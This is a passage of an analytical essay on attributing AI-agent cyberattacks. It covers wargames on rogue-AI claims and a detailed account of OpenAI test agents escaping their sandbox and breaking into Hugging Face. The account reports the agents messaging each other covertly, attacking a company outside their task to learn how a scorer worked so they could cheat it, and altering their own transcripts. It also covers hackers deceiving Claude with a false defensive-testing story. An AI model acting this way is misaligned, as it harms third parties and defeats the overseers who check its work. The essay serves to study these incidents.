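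This would resemble Turla's use of Iranian servers, except that Ardia might have a record of the deception. If its logs included everything the agent had read, they would contain Cormark's hidden instructions.

Belland might still suspect that Ardia added those instructions to the logs afterwards. A copy of the web page saved by an independent archive before the attack would be more convincing, because it would show that the instructions were there when the agent read them. Belland would still have to find out who wrote them.

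## Crisis exercises with an attacker of unknown origin

No government has publicly had to decide whether a deadly cyberattack came from a rival state or a rogue AI. Researchers have studied such decisions through tabletop exercises, in which people play leaders in an invented crisis while observers record their discussions. The most detailed public example is "Robot Insurgency", designed by RAND, an American research organisation.

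### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025, each with different players. The players acted as the senior officials on the US National Security Council and had to recommend to the president how to respond. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

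The first turn was set in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world but did not know who was responsible.

The second turn took place a week later. The players now learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

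| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Thirty-three of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. RAND invited officials from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce. The former officials included deputy secretaries.

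Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND then identified the issues that the players' recommendations depended on. RAND published no votes and did not compare the groups, so readers can't tell whether officials reasoned differently from analysts. The results show which problems experienced people noticed, but not how often a government would choose one response over another.

### A different response for each suspect

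In the first turn, every group discussed who was most likely to be responsible and whether China was involved. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war. They would want to respond forcefully and prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want a broad international coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread.

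The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking it for close cooperation.

Suppose China had announced during the first turn that the agents were its own and had escaped. American officials who believed a false claim might have shared details of their network defences with the attacker. Rejecting a true one would have lost the United States the partner it most needed and might have started a war. The players never faced this choice, but their answers imply that either mistake would do serious harm.

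Players also felt pressure to act early, and said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. In Baliga and colleagues' game-theoretic model, holding back is better when the evidence is ambiguous, but the model covers attacks that are already over. A government that expects another attack soon has more reason to act on poor evidence.

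Players therefore wanted ways to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether its attack was an accident. Smith and colleagues list these as separate needs, because tracing an agent to a Chinese laboratory would not reveal whether anyone there had ordered the attack. Some players suggested capturing copies of the AI model to study. They noted that most people with the skills to do this are employed by AI companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents had done. A captured model might help investigators understand how the agents behaved, but it would not necessarily contain the agents' orders.

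### Measures that do not depend on attribution

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be right whoever was responsible. They identified three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised;
- planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

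These "no-regret" measures limit the damage while investigators work, but they have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre also cuts off the businesses and public services that use it. The players asked for estimates of such side effects and doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of machines at all. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they started from the government's existing list of critical sectors. The measures may also do diplomatic harm, since a rival that saw the United States strengthening its military command systems during a crisis could take this as preparation for war.

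*Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* (Huang, 2026) describes an exercise held in Singapore in October 2025 with government agencies, infrastructure operators, companies and academics. The scenario began with a breach at one company and grew into disruption of essential services. Players warned that attackers might reuse another group's methods as a false flag. They put containing the attack ahead of naming the attacker, and treated attribution as a policy choice that depended on legal and diplomatic consequences as well as evidence.

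RAND's players thought they needed to identify the attacker much sooner, probably because the scenarios differed. The organisers in Singapore had presented the attacks mainly as crime, whereas the Americans were considering military action after 26 deaths. A government can postpone naming a suspect as long as it is only making repairs and issuing warnings.

Huang recommends steps between doing nothing and declaring an emergency, such as sharing information early within an industry. These would let a government respond to a growing attack without committing to an explanation of it.

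### Why the exercise does not test a rogue-AI claim

In the second turn of "Robot Insurgency", the players' own briefers told them that rogue AI agents were responsible, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a foreign government that said so. In a real crisis, the accused state might be the first to offer this explanation, and American intelligence agencies might disagree about it for weeks.

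RAND reports that the players were American officials and analysts, and that nobody played China. No one could therefore deny the attack for Beijing, blame an escaped agent, or refuse to hand over logs. The players wanted China's help against a rogue AI, but no one could agree or refuse on China's behalf. Chinese leaders might have suspected that the agents were American.

The exercise also can't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers chose the attack and its cause. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises news coverage that treats frightening cyberattack scenarios as evidence of a threat. His criticism concerns AI companies' own rehearsals for a catastrophe, but the same caution applies to this exercise.

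RAND plans to repeat the exercise and may give players the ability to attribute the attack quickly. A more direct test would have a Chinese team claim in the first turn that its AI had gone rogue. The organisers could make the claim true for some groups and false for others, without telling the American players which, and compare how often those players believed it in each case.

### "It was the algorithm"

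The closest known test of such a claim included Chinese participants but concerned a weapon, not a cyberattack. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, many with close ties to their governments. In one role-play, one fictional country's weapon hit another's plane and killed the pilot. The country that owned the weapon had to show that it hadn't intended the strike and that an algorithm had gone wrong.

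The participants quickly concluded that neither the United States nor China would believe such an explanation from the other in a tense situation. A country could make its case only if it had done extensive work on safety standards and openness before the accident. A former senior US official who took part called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss general principles.

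This offers only weak support for the sceptic's view that a rival would give a rogue-AI claim little weight, because it comes from one anonymous American's recollection, with no record of how many people played or what they said. The participants also knew they were there to discuss AI safety, so they may have reached this conclusion more easily than they would in a real crisis. The claim could also be true even if it were generally disbelieved, as was apparently the case in the role-play.

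The official also doubted that either country would let the other lead an investigation into an accident involving its military. So the group was drafting standards for such investigations that would let each side trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault. The group also found it hard to agree on what counts as adequate care. One Chinese official, possibly joking, suggested a 75 per cent safety level, which the Americans understood as accepting a one-in-four risk of an accident.

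A team that has really lost control of its forces may also prefer to say nothing. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes a 2018 exercise called Red Horizon, in which teams played the United States, China, Russia and NATO. After a software crash, the game's AI took over the American forces and began preparing a nuclear first strike on Russia and China. The American players asked each other how to signal that it was a mistake. The specialist running their computer systems cancelled the launches by hand with about five seconds to spare, and the other teams learned of the incident only at the final debriefing.

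The Americans had not intended to attack, but they still did not tell the others. The specialist had stopped the launch, so they had no damage to explain. A team whose missiles had landed would have had more reason to speak. This is one episode in a game, but it shows why a rival shouldn't assume that innocent states always come forward.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another exercise, held in Washington on 8 April 2025, in which some players represented American agencies and others represented foreign governments, including China's. The players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. This exercise is closer to the problem of a rogue-AI claim than RAND's second turn is, because the players had to work with unconfirmed intelligence. The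 institute does not report in its short account which explanation they believed or what they did about it.

### Exercises with the cause settled in advance

Several other exercises examine AI crises but leave little doubt about the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, which starts with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The release causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants. The participants' recommendations depended on questions such as whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Because the scenario stated that the release was an accident, the results provide little evidence of how a government would judge another government's claim that a release was accidental.

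Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a workshop held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 by the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five possible futures for 2030, including one in which humans lose control of an AI far more capable than they are. The organisers had written the scenarios beforehand, and the participants discussed their implications but did not investigate an attack. The report recommends that rival AI powers start building the means to cooperate now, as RAND's players also recommended.

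Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France are more useful on evidence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials knew this, but they could not independently assess how dangerous the model was and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

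A government accused of an AI attack could be in the same position. If a company ran the agent, the government might sincerely repeat the company's explanation without being able to check it. The European players also found that acting against the developer meant admitting that their own supervision had failed. A real government would have the same reason not to investigate too closely.

### Who plays China

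In exercises that include China, Americans often play the Chinese side. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant's account of a Hoover Institution wargame in autumn 2025, describes political staffers and China specialists in Washington playing China's military leaders. In that game, a defensive system that used AI made a crisis over Taiwan escalate out of control. Specialists may predict Chinese policy well, but they bring American assumptions about what Beijing would believe.

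In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, gave the attacker's role to an AI agent. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the organisers had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It played against members of two US House committees, who knew that China was the opponent. The agent adapted its attacks to the gaps in their defences, first hitting ports and later the software that schedules cargo. But none of the documented operations included a rogue-AI claim, so they are a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would react to one.

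No exercise published in 2026 appears to have put Chinese participants in a crisis with an attacker of unknown origin, though unofficial talks continue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two Americans who have spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing say the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. They mention shared worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons but no joint exercise.

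### A channel to Beijing

All four "Robot Insurgency" groups considered cooperation with China vital once they knew a rogue AI was responsible. They wanted a back channel set up beforehand, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat. One group added that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet networks, so the channel would need its own secure equipment.

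In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to create something similar. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council one for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as planned and said it would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

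Earlier channels between the United States and China have often failed when they were needed. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The two governments also have no shared definition of an AI incident.

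The embassy bombing is a real case of a government saying it had not meant to attack. Washington apologised and explained that its planners had used outdated maps and picked the wrong building. The United States sent an envoy to present this explanation in detail, but Beijing rejected it.

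## Real intrusions by AI agents and how their source was found

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into the company's systems but could not tell whose agents they were. Five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test.

### How the trail led to OpenAI

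Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which AI model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

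Early press reports gave conflicting dates, but the technical reports that both companies later published settle most of them.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet from their test environment |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later reconstructed |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then run commands on them |
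| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face reconstructed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
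| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on a machine that belonged to neither company. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in at Hugging Face itself to 11 July. The date of the companies' first contact is less certain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on an OpenAI talk at a security conference. The technical report, which came later, gives 17 July.

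Hugging Face's statement mentions only "law enforcement agencies", but Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. The FBI declined to comment, according to Forlini.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, four days after OpenAI's own agents had finished the attack. The alert on 19 July concerned a different intrusion, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that its own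 evidence contained the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset that other hackers could also have searched. The storage account and the server name made the match much stronger. Each company had found its part of the evidence in its own investigation, so a forger would have had to plant matching traces in two places.

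On 21 July the two companies' accounts still did not fully match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that they described different routes into Hugging Face's network. The later reports show that each company had described a different part of the same attack, but at the time a suspicious rival could have taken the mismatch as a sign that OpenAI had invented its account.

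### What Hugging Face could tell from its own evidence

Hugging Face had more evidence than most victims do. While stopping the intrusion, its investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs and compared them with records from Hugging Face's own servers. The investigators could see how the agents had moved through the network and what the agents had taken, but not who had started them.

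The server name correctly pointed to OpenAI, but an investigator could have explained it in other ways. Anyone could have written the name into the attack. Hackers could also have broken into OpenAI and worked from its systems, as Turla did with the Iranian group's servers, and OpenAI would then have been another victim.

The data the agents chose was a better clue. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can hack. A spy agency would have little use for the answers to these tests. But according to OpenAI's report, the agents also took four private code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and staff messaging system. A spy would want all of these, so espionage would have been a reasonable explanation until OpenAI came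 forward.

Forlini reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, noticed the agents had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This counts against sabotage, but it doesn't rule out spying, because spies also avoid damage that would give them away.

Hugging Face concluded in its technical timeline that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Although the company published the timeline after OpenAI's admission and with OpenAI's help, it seems to have been partly wrong about the motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used the agents' own reasoning and found that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

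A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, did the rest. Both of Hugging Face's guesses about the model were wrong because it had assumed that an attacker had got hold of a model already in use.

### What only OpenAI's records could show

No outsider had a copy of the prototype, so nobody could have identified it by comparing its code or behaviour with samples from known models. OpenAI's records were also the only source for what the agents had been trying to do.

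OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why agents might attack another company without being told to. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which contains 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages during the attack, 93 per cent were among the 198. Agents that were stuck looked for help outside the test, and kept going for far longer than a person taking it would have.

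OpenAI also published extracts from the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting. One agent considered running commands on Hugging Face's systems and wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." It took its instructions to cover the test's own target but not Hugging Face. It paused, but another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

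This is the most direct published evidence about what orders the agents had. The agent mentioned its instructions in passing while deciding what to do, and had no obvious reason to misstate them. But OpenAI chose which extracts to publish, and it left out the instructions themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI did not say which it had done, and did not answer when she asked. Few people suspect OpenAI of ordering the attack, so the omission has mattered little. It would matter more if a government were accused of attacking a rival, because the rival would ask for the instructions first.

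OpenAI would have had difficulty inventing its records. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 actions before OpenAI said anything, and false records would have had to match those logs in time and content. If a government blamed a rogue AI, its records would also have to match the victim's logs, provided the victim had kept good ones. But those logs would show only what the agents did, so a forger could leave the record of their actions unchanged and rewrite only their instructions.

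The agents had also made the records less reliable. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to alter them. METR found false entries, all of them small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. An honest developer may therefore hand over logs that show clear signs of tampering. A rival government that found the false entries would probably suspect the developer before it suspected the AI.

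OpenAI's late discovery also makes such a claim harder to judge. The company had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's network, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. The people who dealt with a related breach on 5 July did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

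If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, OpenAI would probably have said no and believed it. Four days later it would have had to say that its agents had done it. Between hostile governments, this change would look like one failed cover story being replaced by another, as in the U-2 affair. An innocent government can avoid this suspicion only by saying at first that it does not know whether it was responsible.

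OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion when it did was also partly luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. OpenAI also reported that on 26 May, agents on an unrelated task had used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. It found no link to the July attack. Developers may well have had other accidents that neither they nor the victims recognised.

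### What outside reviewers confirmed

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

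METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent, calling itself PHASEONE[big], gave other agents hundreds of assignments, and some of those agents passed work on to others. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their tasks. This account supports OpenAI's main claim, because the orders it describes came from other agents.

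METR acknowledges most of the review's limits. OpenAI supplied the data, set the period under review and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the review's conclusions. METR's assignment did not include checking OpenAI's own report. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

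If OpenAI had ordered the attack and wanted to hide the order, it could have withheld the transcripts containing it. The reviewers would have had a fair chance of noticing, because hundreds of other agents were discussing the attack on the message board and might have mentioned the order. But the reviewers were studying how the models behaved, not whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted the attack.

OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings. This is weaker support because only OpenAI has publicly described what CrowdStrike checked, and CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

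| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's records | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI agents carry out the attack? | Yes | Yes | METR and Redwood confirmed it from transcripts |
| Whose agents were they? | Unknown on 16 July, though a server name pointed to OpenAI | OpenAI's | METR and Redwood studied them at OpenAI |
| Which models did they use? | Unknown | A prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | METR names both |
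| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | To steal test solutions | To get a passing score by cheating | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Did a person order it? | Could not tell | No, but the prompt is unpublished | Not examined directly, though agents gave each other orders |

### How other countries received the explanation

Chinese news media repeated OpenAI's explanation without apparent doubt. *新闻分析丨美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on 23 July, reported that an American AI test had gone out of control. It gave as much attention to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after American models refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Two days later, *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site Guancha,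 repeated Reuters' reporting that OpenAI had been slow to recognise its own agents. It quoted experts who criticised OpenAI for carelessness, but none who suspected a deliberate attack.

Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, also accepted the account in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* and used it to argue that countries should cooperate on governing AI. The headline overstates GLM-5.2's role, since Hugging Face says only that it used the model to study the attacker's logs. In Russia, Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* (2026) treated OpenAI's agents as the cause. These articles come from journalists and a private company and are not official positions, although Xinhua rarely departs from the Chinese government's line.

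Some commentators suspected that OpenAI's story was too convenient. A columnist for the South African technology site Stuff (2026) speculated that the AI industry had orchestrated the affair to attract money, and noted that Nvidia had announced an alliance for secure AI soon afterwards. The columnist called this "tinfoil-hat" material and said that none of it was factual. In the United States, Straight Arrow found opinion split over whether the announcement was a publicity stunt. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, accepted that the breach was real but argued that self-serving hype about a rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong remedies. All these critics suspected commercial motives, and none proposed that OpenAI was covering for a government.

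People readily accepted OpenAI's explanation, but that is little evidence of how a rival would receive one after an attack on its own systems. Hugging Face is an American company, and neither OpenAI nor the US government had an obvious reason to attack it, so once the evidence led to OpenAI, an accident was already the most likely explanation. If an observer put the probability of an accident at 95 per cent, OpenAI's statement would raise it only to about 97 per cent, using the rates assumed earlier for innocent and guilty claimants (90 and 60 per cent). The same claim moved Belland only from 10 per cent to 14. Most people who believed OpenAI would have done so even if its claim had provided no evidence.

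Chinese journalists also had reasons to like the story, which embarrassed a leading American company and showed a Chinese model succeeding where American ones had refused to help. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the same combination of an American attacker, an American victim and a Chinese tool in the defence. China lost nothing by believing OpenAI, but if the agents had copied private code from Zhipu, accepting the explanation would have meant giving up a serious grievance against the United States.

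Schneier asked his readers to imagine the reverse, with a Chinese company's model breaking into Hugging Face, and predicted an international crisis. This is a guess, but the difficulty of getting access to evidence supports it. American investigators would have wanted at least as much access as METR had, and probably much more. OpenAI had invited METR, but still allowed it to quote only 30 short extracts from the agents' reasoning verbatim, because it regarded the rest as trade secrets. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to offer American officials more than OpenAI offered a reviewer it had invited.

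### Similar accidents and an unidentified attacker

Other developers soon disclosed incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic's Claude models had accessed three companies during tests, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2026). Similar reports that summer also involved Meta. An investigator who finds an unknown AI agent in a network now has to consider several developers' tests as possible sources, as well as spies and criminals. The developers can help by checking their logs, but only if they learn of the intrusion and are willing to look.

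The source of an attack may also remain unknown. In October 2026, researchers reported attempts by AI agents on US and Canadian government websites but could not name the source with confidence. Hugging Face's investigators were in the same position on 16 July, before OpenAI supplied the other half of the evidence. Failed attempts are even harder to trace. Hugging Face's investigators had thousands of recorded actions, stolen credentials and a list of the data the agents had opened, which was their best clue to the motive. An agent that never gets in leaves only a record of what it tried.

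The choice of victim is also less useful for identifying the attacker here. Many states and criminals want access to government websites, while an agent stuck on a test might try one simply because it seemed likely to contain something useful. If the United States had blamed a foreign government for these attempts, the accused government might have had no way to prove that the agents belonged to someone else.

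### An espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which hackers used its Claude model to break into organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the group succeeded against only a few of them.

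Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It searched the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through the stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from searching a network to breaking in, or to decide which data to take. This was still a directed operation by the definitions used here.

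A victim would have had great difficulty distinguishing this campaign from an accident like OpenAI's, because in both cases its logs would show an AI agent working through the network faster than any human could. The operators of the Chinese campaign made their decisions in exchanges with Claude that the victims could not see. Pauses in the activity would not have proved that a human was involved, since OpenAI's agents also stopped at times to wait for permission from each other. A state therefore could not have shown that it hadn't ordered an attack by pointing to the lack of human activity in the victim's logs.

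Anthropic could see more because Claude runs on its servers. It had the hackers' account records and their instructions, including the false story that Claude was helping with defensive security tests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was the developer and held the evidence about the AI's orders. But Anthropic's evidence showed people directing the AI, and Anthropic had no reason to protect them.

Anthropic's account is hard to check. Security researchers criticised the company for publishing no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the hackers used or fingerprints of their files. Defenders normally use these to search their own networks for the same intruders, and other analysts use them to test an attribution. Anthropic also did not explain what linked the hackers to the Chinese state. Some critics suspected that the report was partly advertising, since it made Claude look powerful.

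The criticism of the attribution to China is fair, because readers have to take Anthropic's word for who was directing Claude. Indicators might have helped less than the critics hoped, because the hackers relied mostly on freely available tools that many others use. But the indicators would still have let the targets' security teams confirm parts of the story. The account of how much work the AI did is easier to believe, because Anthropic had direct records of it and the intrusion at Hugging Face has since shown that agents can do such work with no human help.

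Investigators can't count on a developer to hold these records in future. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines so that none of its data would leave the company. Hackers can run an open-weight model the same way, and then the only record of their instructions is on computers they control.
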